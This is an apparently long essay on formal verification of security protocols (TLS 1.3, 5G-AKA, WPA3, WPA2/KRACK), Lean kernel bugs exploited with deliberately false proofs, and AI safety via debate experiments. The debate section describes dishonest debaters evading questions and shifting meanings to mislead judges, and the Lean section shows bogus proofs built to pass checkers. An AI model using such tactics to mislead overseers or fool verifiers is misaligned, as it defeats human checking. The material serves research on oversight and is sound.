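A proper study of designs would need a list of protocols chosen without knowledge of which were broken. The researchers would count the messages, options and states in each protocol and give them all the same scrutiny, for example by checking the same security properties against the same attacker with the same tool. The Clark-Jacob library provides short protocols for such a comparison, but long ones are harder to include because analysing one can take months.

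## 2016 to 2026: what formal analysis found in standards that had passed expert review

By the mid-2010s, tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif could analyze protocols far longer than those in the Clark-Jacob library. Researchers began applying them to the standards behind web browsing, mobile phones, payment cards and Wi-Fi, which committees of specialists had discussed for years. The results are the most direct evidence available of what informal review misses in large designs.

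### TLS 1.3, analysed while still a draft

The TLS working group used to fix the protocol after someone published an attack, either with an extension, as it did for renegotiation, or in the next version. After 2011 the attacks came too quickly for this to work. When the group started drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014, it invited academics to analyse the drafts before release.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin and showed that it met its goals for authentication and key exchange. They then added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask for a user's certificate after the handshake. This allowed a malicious site to impersonate its visitor to another server, much as in the triple handshake attack. The user's signature covered a hash of the handshake messages that left out the Finished messages, so the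 hash could be identical in two different connections. A signature made for one connection would then be valid in the other.

Draft 11 fixed this by including the Finished message in what the user signs. Someone had already suggested the change during informal review, but the working group did not know that security depended on it.

The drafts then changed so much that the analysts had to build a new model. In *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues examined draft 21 in 2017, when the text was nearly final. The modelling took about three months, most of it spent breaking the proofs into pieces that Tamarin could handle. Proving everything then took about a week, and one proof was almost a million lines long.

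The specification lists eight properties the handshake must have. Cremers and colleagues modelled six of them and proved that they hold, with one reservation about authentication. A server that asks for a certificate may reject it and carry on as if it had accepted it, so the user's software can't tell whether the server considers the user authenticated. Suppose a server stores data from authenticated users in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log. A user who has sent a certificate might then send confidential data that ends up in the log. The working group decided to leave this problem to applications. The behaviour breaks none of the eight requirements, so whether it counts as a flaw depends on what users assume, as it did for the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

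The two properties missing from the model were identity protection and protection against an attacker who forces both sides to use an older version or weaker algorithms. Another team had covered such downgrades in a ProVerif analysis of draft 18. It did not model late requests for certificates, so it missed the problem there, although it found a similar one in a different feature.

TLS 1.3 also dropped many of the options in TLS 1.2. *TLS 1.3 Verification* (Blanchet, 2017) gives two reasons for the new version, to remove broken old cryptography and to improve speed. Every remaining encryption method also authenticates the data, which rules out the encryption-only setting behind all the broken IPsec configurations. To improve speed, however, the designers added features. One lets a returning user's browser send data in its first message, but TLS itself does not stop an attacker from replaying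 that data.

If TLS 1.3 proves more secure than its predecessors, it will be impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from removing options and how much from the analysis, because both came with the same release. The two probably also reinforced each other, since each option the designers removed left less to model.

### 5G: missing requirements and a missing name

5G-AKA, the protocol that logs a phone in to a 5G network, is a revision of one that phones have used since 3G. The standards body, 3GPP, had proved the 3G version secure by hand in an extended form of BAN logic. The proof left out dishonest participants and covered a simplified protocol in which the SIM card's counter always agrees with the phone company's.

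Three parties take part in a login: the phone, the network whose mast it is using, and the user's own phone company, called the home network. The SIM card and the home network share a secret key K and each keep a counter, SQN. To start, the home network picks a random number R and computes a tag with a keyed function f1:

tag = f1(K, SQN, R)

The phone accepts this challenge if the tag is correct and the counter is higher than its own. A nonce chosen by the phone would make the counter unnecessary, but older SIM cards could not generate random numbers. The counter requires a procedure for resynchronising the two sides, with its own messages and errors.

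In *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), Basin, Radomirović and colleagues first had to work through 722 pages in four documents to establish what the protocol was supposed to achieve. They found that important requirements were missing. The standard does not explicitly require injective agreement between the phone and the local network on the session key, although the protocol's main purpose is to set up that key.

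The design was also still changing. In February 2018, Dehnel-Wild and Cremers warned in *Security vulnerability in 5G-AKA draft* that the current draft would let an outsider impersonate another user to a local network. The March draft introduced a different weakness. Previously, the home network had sent the user's permanent identity with the challenge. In the new draft, it sent the identity only after the phone had answered, apparently to stop a dishonest local network from collecting the identities of people who were not there. The session key and the identity now travelled in separate messages, and the standard did not require the link between the two networks to track which key belonged to which identity. If two logins ran at once, the local network could attach the wrong identity to a key, and the home network could bill the wrong customer.

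A reasonable privacy improvement had therefore damaged authentication, and the final version, from June 2018, still had the problem. Basin and colleagues proposed either stating the missing requirement or having the last message repeat the encrypted identity that the phone sent at the start.

Whether a network is vulnerable depends on how its operator built these internal links. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019), in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, found that an operator could follow the standard correctly and still end up with an insecure system. Their model had four parties because the standard splits the home network in two, as Cremers (2019) explained. The model by Basin and colleagues treated the home network as one party but modelled the counters and privacy in more detail.

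Another weakness in 5G-AKA is that the challenge does not name the local network. The phone can confirm which network its home network has approved only by using the new key successfully, and the standard does not clearly require it to wait for that. The proposed repair adds the name to the tag:

tag = f1(K, SQN, R, name of local network)

This is essentially the repair Lowe made 23 years earlier. A Tamarin proof shows that once the message includes the name, the phone no longer needs the additional exchange to confirm the key. The repair adds one item to the message but reduces the number of messages the login needs, so whether it makes the design more complex depends on the measure.

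The analysis also confirmed a privacy weakness that researchers had already described for 3G. A phone gives different error replies to a wrong tag and an outdated counter, and an attacker with a fake mast can use the difference to recognise a phone seen before. The 3G proof could not have revealed this because it left out resynchronisation. The 5G standard required privacy only against eavesdroppers, so here too the design met its requirement, which was too weak.

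Without guidance, Tamarin could not prove even that an ordinary 5G login can finish. Basin and colleagues spent several person-months writing about 1,000 lines of code to guide its search. With that code, Tamarin completed all the proofs and found all the attacks in about five hours. Cremers and Dehnel-Wild worked with 3GPP to get their repairs adopted, and ETH Zurich's *ETH researchers uncover security gaps in 5G mobile communication standard* (2018) reported that Basin's team was in contact with 3GPP about improvements.

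In 2021 David Basin and Ralf Sasse, who had worked on the 5G analysis, published a Tamarin analysis of the EMV payment-card standard with Jorge Toro-Pozo. *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the EMV analysis for weaknesses in contactless payment that can let someone pay without being verified as the cardholder.

### WPA3: a standard that had already been patched

A phone joining a home Wi-Fi network that uses WPA3 proves that it knows the password by using a protocol called Simultaneous Authentication of Equals (SAE). SAE had received unusually thorough scrutiny. Its inventor, Dan Harkins, published it in 2008, and it entered the main Wi-Fi standard in 2016. Vanhoef and Ronen later found several vulnerabilities by studying real devices, and the 2020 edition of the standard included the patches. Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) analysed that edition in *What a Mesh* and found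 more than 20 previously undocumented issues.

The protocol has two rounds, and the two devices do the same thing in each. Both first turn the password into a secret number P. In the first round, each device picks two random numbers, r and m, and sends

s = r + m and E = P^(−m)

Each then combines the values it receives, s′ and E′, with its own r to get a key:

K = (P^(s′) · E′)^r = (P^(r′+m′) · P^(−m′))^r = P^(r·r′)

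The random m′ cancels out, so both devices arrive at the same K. The calculation uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly recover an exponent from the result. In the second round, each device shows that it has the right key by sending a hash of the key and both first-round messages.

One part of the standard sets out SAE's messages and mathematics. Another describes the program inside a single device as a state machine, with four states called Nothing, Committed, Confirmed and Accepted, and rules for moving between them. Metere and colleagues modelled each part separately. They used ProVerif for the messages, with a Dolev-Yao attacker, and ASMETA for the state machine. ASMETA can check whether a device might get stuck, which ProVerif is not suited to. The ASMETA model had no attacker, so the team examined its findings by hand to see whether anyone could exploit them.

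#### A check that got lost

Analysis with ProVerif showed that a device would accept copies of the messages it had just sent as proof that the other side knew the password. The two sides behave identically, so all the calculations work on the copies. Ferguson and Schneier had criticised IKE in 1999 for the same type of flaw.

The fix is to reject a message that repeats the device's own values. A description of the protocol published by the IETF in 2015 already contained this check, but it was dropped from the message description when the protocol entered the Wi-Fi standard in 2016. The check was later put back, incorrectly, in the state machine, which programmers may treat as only an example. In 2019, researchers found the flaw in several products by exploiting it in tests. Programmers then fixed the products, but the message description in the 2020 standard still lacked the check.

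#### A device that gets stuck

The standard's state machine did not specify what a device in the Committed state should do after receiving an invalid first-round message, and it had the device turn off the timer that might have ended the session. The session would stay open forever. Another rule, a sensible precaution, allows only one unfinished session with each partner, so the partner could not try again. The repair adds the missing transitions so that the device deletes the failed session.

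#### An issue that needed both descriptions

Since 2020, a Wi-Fi network has been able to use several passwords, each with an identifier, and a device can specify which one it wants. If two devices contact each other at the same moment and specify different valid passwords, then according to the message description, each should use the password the other specified, so they compute different keys and the login fails. The state machine instead treats different identifiers as an error.

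When each is read separately, the message description permits the choice and the state machine appears to handle it. Comparing the two shows that both devices have followed the rules and neither has a reason to change its request. Nothing in the standard stops them from trying and failing indefinitely. This matters most in mesh networks, where devices connect directly to each other and often start at the same time.

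The comparison also showed that an apparent attack on password identifiers in the message model was a false alarm, because a check in the state machine prevents it. Metere and colleagues still wanted the message description corrected, since a programmer might implement it without the state machine.

#### What the committee accepted

The team presented 25 corrections to the Wi-Fi standards group, and Harkins was among those who assessed them. The group accepted 19 and included them in the next edition, published in 2025. It acknowledged the other six as real issues but considered them too unlikely to justify a change. The accepted corrections restore the lost check and delete sessions that use an unknown password identifier. They also solve the problem with password identifiers in mesh networks by removing the option to use them there.

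Many of the corrections are minor, so "over 20 issues" does not mean over 20 attacks. One correction deletes the word "random" from the description of a procedure that isn't random. But small omissions can reach real products. In hostapd, a widely used open-source Wi-Fi program, the team found the same failure to delete a session after an unknown password identifier.

Metere and colleagues list 18 changes (one covers two of the 19 corrections), and 12 of them are to the state machine. This fits the idea that flaws accumulate where a design has many states and special cases. However, the team tested the state machine by running scenarios through it step by step, which may have exposed more of its errors. The most serious flaw in authentication was a missing comparison in a two-round exchange, a mistake that could also occur in a very short protocol.

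### Making analysis cheaper

The main obstacle to formally analysing every standard is labour. Cosler and colleagues report that earlier analyses took 12 person-months for WPA2 and six to seven for SPDM, a protocol that computer components use to identify themselves to each other. The researchers involved told them that much of this time went on finding ways to guide Tamarin's search.

Their neural network takes over this part. It learns by reinforcement, trying proof steps and adjusting its choices based on which ones complete part of a proof. It trains from scratch on each protocol and is not a language model. The table compares the number of properties it proved on the four hardest models with the numbers for Tamarin's better built-in search and for guidance that experts had written by hand.

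| Model | Properties | Built-in search | Expert guidance | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G login | 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| 5G handover between masts | 20 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| SPDM | 49 | 43 | 48 | 37 |
| WPA2 | 85 | 43 | 75 | 73 |
| All four | 167 | 98 | 155 | 132 |

The network proved 79% of the properties, against 59% for the built-in search and 93% with expert guidance. Each of these models took between 4.5 and 20 hours. On SPDM the network did worse than the built-in search, because single steps were too slow for it to explore many alternatives. People had already written the models and the intermediate results that break up the proofs, so the network replaces only part of the work.

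Language models can now write the protocol models too. Xiao and colleagues built MASTA, which turns an ordinary English description of a protocol into a Tamarin model and runs the analysis. Its three agents all use the language model Qwen 3.5-plus. One writes the protocol's rules, another writes the security properties, and the third reads Tamarin's output and assigns fixes to the other two.

The MASTA evaluation used ten protocols and 139 altered versions of them, for 149 tasks in total. Of the altered versions, 101 had harmless changes and 38 had deliberate flaws. The evaluation compared MASTA with three general coding agents on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. OpenCode used the same language model as MASTA, while Codex used GPT-5.5 and Claude Code used Opus 4.7.

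| What the score measures | MASTA | OpenCode | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol steps match an expert's model | 0.829 | 0.762 | 0.615 | 0.724 |
| Security properties match the expert's | 0.699 | 0.430 | 0.586 | 0.643 |
| Tamarin reaches the same verdicts | 0.567 | 0.526 | 0.534 | 0.594 |
| Harmless changes appear in the model | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| Deliberate flaws come to light | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.961 | 0.753 |

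MASTA scored 1.000 for exposing all 38 deliberate flaws and took an average of 21 minutes per task. But a flaw counts as found if Tamarin rejects at least one property that the flaw should break, for whatever reason, so a model so faulty that every property failed would also score 1.000. The score for matching verdicts is a better guide to false alarms. It is only 0.567, although it also deducts points for proofs shorter than the expert's. An analyst would still have to check whether a reported flaw is in the protocol or in the model.

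In a smaller test on five protocols, removing the coordinating agent reduced three of the five scores to zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the coordinator is essential, but in the main results OpenCode, which has no coordinator, exposed 87% of the flaws with the same language model. Two agents that divide the work therefore seem to need coordination more than a single agent does.

The benchmark is also much easier than the standards described above. It includes only protocols that Tamarin can analyse automatically in under ten minutes, which excludes anything like 5G-AKA. Some of the expert models are public, so the language models may have been trained on them. Progress has been rapid, though. The best score on another 2026 benchmark, Li, Zhang and colleagues' *CrypFormBench*, was 48.7 out of 100, but that was from Claude 3.5, which is now several generations old.

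MASTA also started from clear descriptions that Xiao and colleagues had written for the purpose. In the 5G and WPA3 analyses, the analysts spent much of their effort deciding what the standard meant, and they found several of the faults this way. The WPA3 state machine, for instance, waited for an event that no rule produced, and the team noticed only when their test scenario kept failing. A language model that chose a sensible interpretation without reporting it would produce a working formal model and hide the mistake. Automated modelling will be more useful for reviewing standards if it also lists every gap it filled.

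### How often review misses a flaw

These cases show that expert review can miss serious flaws, even in standards that matter to billions of people. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers choose which standards to analyse, and a study that finds an attack is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. Paulson's complaint that the field rewards new attacks applies here too. For example, early in 2016 a research consortium used ProVerif to show that the main handshake in draft 11 of TLS 1.3 was secure, a result that Cremers and colleagues cite from a post on the working group's mailing list.

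Public collections of models give a different impression from the famous cases. Li and colleagues gathered 3,590 distinct model files for seven tools to build their benchmark, and ran them all.

| Result | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No violation found | 1,280 | 36% |
| Violation found | 557 | 16% |
| Error | 972 | 27% |
| Ran out of time | 781 | 22% |

Among the files that produced a verdict, 30% had a violation, compared with 52% of the protocols in the Clark-Jacob library. The 30% isn't a failure rate for reviewed designs either, because the files include textbook examples, several versions of the same protocol, and models of protocols that researchers already knew were broken. Almost half of the files produced no verdict, and those may well be the more complex ones.

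Calculating a rate would also require a count of the flaws that reviewers caught. Committees fix many problems in drafts without anyone publishing a paper about them, so the published record includes the flaws that review missed but few of those it caught.

Finally, a clean result covers only the properties that someone chose to check. In the 53 recent studies that Tudorache and colleagues reviewed, authentication appeared 38 times and confidentiality 35 times, but accountability, meaning the ability to prove afterwards who was responsible, appeared only seven times. They suggest that researchers may be less likely to check properties that take more effort to model. If so, a standard that has passed expert review and been formally verified may still have flaws in the properties that are hardest to model.

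## 2017 to 2026: failures in designs and tools that had been proved correct

In 2017, researchers showed that an attacker within radio range could read traffic that the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 was supposed to protect. A security proof for WPA2 had been published twelve years earlier, and it still appears to be correct.

WPA2 has two main parts. The first is a four-way handshake between a phone joining the network and the access point (at home, the router). They swap nonces in the first two messages, and each side combines these with a secret derived from the Wi-Fi password to compute a session key. The third message prompts the phone to install the key (start encrypting with it), and the fourth confirms this. The second part encrypts each packet of data using the session key and a packet counter, which starts at zero when the phone installs a key and rises by one with every packet.

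The counter must never repeat under the same key. Key and counter together produce a string of random-looking bits, the keystream, which the phone combines with the packet by exclusive-or (written ⊕). If two packets m₁ and m₂ get the same keystream s, anyone who records both can compute

(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream cancels out, so someone who can guess one packet can work out the other.

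*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) had shown that the handshake produces a secret key and confirms to each party who the other is. Other proofs had shown that the encryption is secure as long as the counter never repeats.

But radio messages get lost. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third, and a phone that followed the standard would reinstall the same key and reset the counter to zero. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK.

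The attack contradicts neither proof. The attacker doesn't learn the session key and can't impersonate anyone in the handshake, so the 2005 result still holds. The encryption proofs assume a counter that never repeats, but here it does, so those proofs don't apply. *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) explained that the flaw was in how the handshake and the encryption interacted.

### What the WPA2 model left out

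*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) identified three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the attack.

- The model did not represent the properties of the encryption, so a repeated counter had no consequences.
- It included only one of WPA2's counters, the one for the group key that protects broadcasts, and assumed that this counter always rises.
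- Each party went through its steps once, in order. The real standard lets a phone return to an earlier state when the third message arrives again.

The second simplification is the hardest to defend, because it assumes something that is false for devices that follow the standard. In 2017, *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the verification company Galois, said that the earlier models matched the specification as far as anyone knew and that they deliberately left out the relevant behaviour. Given the 2020 analysis, that assessment was too generous.

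According to the 2005 paper's abstract, the proof also holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies". That may well be true for the properties the proof covers. But resending a lost message is a failure recovery strategy, so a reader could easily have concluded that someone had already checked what happens when the third message arrives twice.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green blamed the standards body for much of the delay in finding the bug. Researchers had trouble getting the Wi-Fi standard, and it contained only scattered pseudocode, with no formal description of the handshake's states. Green also thought that people hadn't examined the two parts together because the number of cases grows exponentially. A reader commented on the post that the number of cases doesn't grow that way, and that if the committee had demanded a proof, it would have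 been easy to produce and would have exposed the bug.

Vanhoef found the flaw while reading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to check a claim for another paper. He noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. An expert reader had found what a formal method left out, the reverse of the Needham-Schroeder case, in which a formal method exposed a flaw that expert readers had missed.

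### Proving the repaired version

In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around both the first official repair and the slightly different countermeasures they had suggested themselves. A phone in power-saving mode misses changes to the group key while it sleeps, so it receives the current key when it wakes. Their new attack combined the messages used in this mode with ordinary key messages. They concluded that key reinstallation was harder to prevent than they had expected, and that someone should model the standard formally.

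Cremers and colleagues did so in Tamarin. Their model has seven types of state machine, covering the handshake, the distribution of group keys and the power-saving mode, and it allows any number of devices and sessions. It also has an encryption layer that can fail. Decryption follows the usual kind of equation,

sndec(snenc(m, k, n), k) = m

where k is the key and n is the counter value. With this equation alone, a repeated n does no harm, so Cremers and colleagues added a rule: an attacker who obtains snenc(m₁, k, n) and snenc(m₂, k, n), with m₁ different from m₂, learns k. This is harsher than reality, since real counter reuse typically exposes messages and not the whole key. A secrecy proof that survives the harsher rule also covers the milder case.

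Without the repairs, the model allows the KRACK attacks. With them, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake provides injective agreement in both directions. The proof has about 70 lemmas, a few of which needed manual guidance. The others took about two hours of computing, nearly all of it on two lemmas showing that neither side repeats a counter value. Green's critic was therefore right that the analysis was feasible, but it was not easy, since it took 12 person-months.

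The most important repair is a simple rule that a phone must not reset the counter of a key it is already using. A second repair has the phone delete its group key before going to sleep. This is meant to stop an attacker from replaying old broadcasts to the phone, which the 2018 attack had made possible despite the official fix. But replayed broadcasts don't violate any of the properties in the 2020 proof, and Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that they neither found such an attack on the repaired version nor proved it impossible. Elsewhere in the paper they write that their analysis proves the absence of all these attacks, so a reader who skipped the discussion of limits wouldn't know that the second repair lacks such a proof.

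### An assumption about who holds the key

TLS 1.3 lets two parties who already share a secret key authenticate with that key instead of certificates. When a message passes a check with the key, the recipient infers that the other holder of the key sent it. This inference is valid only if the recipient can be sure that it didn't send the message itself.

In 2019, *Selfie*, by Drucker and Gueron, showed that a TLS 1.3 client can complete a handshake without reaching its intended partner. This can happen when a machine acts as a client in some connections and as a server in others, and uses the same key for both. An attacker who doesn't know the key can send the machine's own messages back to it, so that its client side completes a handshake with its server side and treats it as the partner. This is a reflection attack, like those found against IKE and WPA3. It surprised Drucker and Gueron,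 given all the formal analysis of the TLS 1.3 drafts.

In *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), Nadim Kobeissi explained what went wrong in one of those analyses, which he had worked on. The team had built a symbolic model and a computational one. The symbolic model counted authentication as correct whenever the other party was one of the key's owners, so a client that authenticated to itself passed the check. The computational model, which represents probabilities and computing effort, assigned each key to exactly one client and one server. Kobeissi described this as "inadvertently implementing a mitigation" that the standard did not contain.

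*Guidance for External Pre-Shared Key (PSK) Usage in TLS* (Housley, Hoyland and colleagues, 2022) now states the assumption on which security depends, that exactly one client and one server know each key and that they never switch roles. It also describes a more general attack than Selfie. If A, B and C share a key, an attacker can redirect A's connection from B to C without A noticing. Selfie is the special case in which the attacker redirects the connection back to A.

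Kobeissi argued that Selfie hardly matters in practice, because a client that connects to itself will receive data that makes no sense and the connection will fail. This is plausible for a web browser, but less so for the peer-to-peer networks that Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where every machine answers the same kinds of requests it sends. The argument also doesn't apply to the three-party version, since C may give A a sensible answer.

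People understandably share keys to avoid the work of giving every pair of devices its own. A thousand devices that all talk to each other form 499,500 pairs, and the devices may have only a numeric keypad. If a group does share a key, Housley and colleagues accept either exchanging names after the handshake or mixing both names into the key the parties actually use. Both precautions make explicit who is talking to whom, as Lowe's fix did.

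A formal tool could have found Selfie if given the right model. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas, 2021) models keys that don't belong to a fixed client and server. The analyzer, which tries to list every essentially different way a protocol can run, found the attack and verified two fixes.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

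The reasoning in the WPA2 and TLS proofs needed no correction, but a proof-checking program with a bug can accept an invalid proof.

Lean limits this danger by requiring people to trust only a small kernel. The kernel should reject any bad proof, even one from a faulty search program or an AI system, so people can concentrate their review there. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. But a bug in the kernel can affect every proof it checks. If the kernel is unsound, meaning that it accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction.

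The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure, starting from any positive whole number, eventually leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI, that had no missing steps and that Lean accepted.

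The apparent disproof relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developer's account, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July and reported the bug, and the Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. The kernel had skipped part of its checking for certain unusual definitions of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a definition that lists the ways to build a kind of object, and it is nested if the object can contain, for instance, a list of objects of the same kind, as a folder can contain a list of folders. The bug was in one of the more elaborate features of a deliberately small program, which fits the complexity argument, though one bug is weak evidence.

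### Why a second checker helps

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs from people or programs that might be dishonest. Comparator protected against an earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol and which the developers fixed on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), that bug could be exploited only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. But comparator did not stop the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because the fault persisted when Lean exported the proof for rechecking.

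A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. The main argument for independent checkers is that programmers working separately will probably not make all the same mistakes, so a proof that exploits a mistake in one checker should fail in another.

How much this helps depends on where the bad proofs come from. Suppose, for illustration, that two checkers each accept one faulty proof in a thousand and their bugs are unrelated. Together they would accept one in a million. But a dishonest author can design a proof to get past both, and needs only one usable bug in each. Kumar demonstrated this with a proof that exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Someone else had already reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developers had just fixed it, so Lean's notes on the Collatz bug advised users to update both programs.

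In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a margin. Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. The company's article, *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, states that Lean's kernel was not at fault this time. Lean has an optional shortcut, `native_decide`, that settles a question by compiling and running a program, then accepts the answer as an axiom. For one extreme input, the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a text gave a different result from its logical definition. That contradiction was enough to prove any statement.

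| Fault in Lean, 2026 | Where it was | What would have exposed a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's bug, fixed 22 July | Kernel | Rechecking with comparator |
| Collatz bug, fixed 28 July | Kernel | Rechecking with an up-to-date nanoda |
| Text-cutting bug, published in September | Compiled code, outside the kernel | Reading the list of axioms the proof used |

Any user can have Lean print the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for the margin proof included the extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem within about three hours and the mismatch itself within five days. Their release notes for 14 September also list fixes for three kernel soundness bugs that AI testing had found, which may include the ones from July.

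### Whether written assumptions helped

People who use formal methods have a reasonable defence. Galois compares a proof to smoothing out part of an adhesive sheet with air bubbles under it, so that the next person knows exactly which area is clear and can work on the rest. Kobeissi makes a similar point about TLS 1.3, where each study had listed what it covered. On this view, a failure outside the proof does not discredit it, and the written assumptions let people find and repair the cause.

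These cases support the claim that a proof makes the cause of a failure easier to find. Cremers and colleagues could point to three specific simplifications in a fifteen-year-old model, and Kobeissi could point to two definitions. Even the mistaken BAN proof listed the false belief among its assumptions. When a committee merely agrees that a design looks secure, it leaves no such list to check after a failure.

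They give much less support to the idea that people can use written assumptions to decide where to look beforehand. Galois says a principled researcher would have used the WPA2 proofs that way, but Vanhoef started from a line of code, twelve years after the proof. Kobeissi's team made an assumption inadvertently, so it can't have served as a warning to anyone. An expert could have found it in the model, but people setting up TLS don't read ProVerif files. Housley and colleagues stated it in ordinary English three years after the attack.

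Lean's developers made repairs quickly. They controlled the code, and a proof of a contradiction left no doubt that something was wrong. Repairs to WPA2 took longer. The first official fix failed, and a formal model of the repaired protocol came three years after the attack.

The best evidence for the defence is a test that Gopinathan described in April 2026 in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Ten AI agents had written a file-compression program in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the proofs and documentation so that they wouldn't discourage Claude from looking for bugs, then had Claude run the program more than 105 million times on deliberately odd inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find a bug in the unverified part that reads archive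 files and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proofs covered neither part, so anyone who knew their scope could have identified both in advance as places where bugs might remain.

However, the proof doesn't fully explain the absence of memory errors. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that the program itself compressed, so it would still be true if the program crashed on every damaged file. Claude, which didn't know the code had been verified, attributed the lack of memory errors to the Lean language.

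## 2018 to 2026: AI debate, tried with people and models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge picks the side that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. If the training works, people can later use the opening answers without running the debate.

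AI debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether this is true of a given task.

### Why one disputed step may be enough

The judge may not need to read the full case for an answer, which may be far too long. Suppose Alice gives the wrong number of primes up to about a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

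The judge has done 20 additions and one check instead of a million checks. This works because Bob needs to expose only one error, and Alice loses if she abandons a disputed claim and switches to another argument.

Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which is thought to include many problems that nobody could solve directly in a reasonable time. However, the proof allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to choose.

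### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. The two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They chose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Both players were search programs that tested thousands of continuations on the judge before each move.

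In one version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. In the other, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. In this second version, an image counted as a success for honesty only if the liar would have lost with every false digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the story | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
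| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped in every case, but the rule about naming a digit made the biggest difference. Starting from four pixels without the rule, two more pixels added 14.7 percentage points, while the rule added 25.5. The rule is very short and works by reducing the liar's options.

The experiment provides little evidence about people or verbal arguments. The judge can see a pixel directly, whereas most statements in an ordinary debate are open to dispute.

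### Rules added after trials with people, 2019 and 2020

A team at OpenAI then tested debate with people on both sides, in trials in late 2019 that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The team used short physics puzzles that the debaters understood well but that confused the judges. One was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

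The early debates used free text and didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or drew attention away from the weak parts of their case.

The team therefore had each side make a few claims and the other side object, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This structure made it harder for debaters to avoid questions, but the result depended more on exact wording, and 250 characters were too few to define unfamiliar concepts. A debater could use "the iceberg's displacement" in one sense to defend one step and in another to defend the next.

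The team addressed this with cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent taken at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't reinterpret the statement to fit. Such copies are easy to arrange with AI systems but not with people, so the team designed substitutes, such as letting a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

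By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported on the next stage, the list had grown.

| Problem | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Dishonest debaters evade questions | Fixed format that narrows to one disputed claim |
| True claims add up to a misleading impression | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| "True" is itself ambiguous | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
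| A statement changes meaning later | Cross-examination of an earlier copy |
| A debater returns to the same question forever | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Debaters are uncertain and need to give probabilities | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are |
| The answer to one question depends on another | Debaters answer on the assumption that the opponent's earlier answers are true |

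The trials with people needed further arrangements, including a screening test for judges and a neutral person to explain what a question meant.

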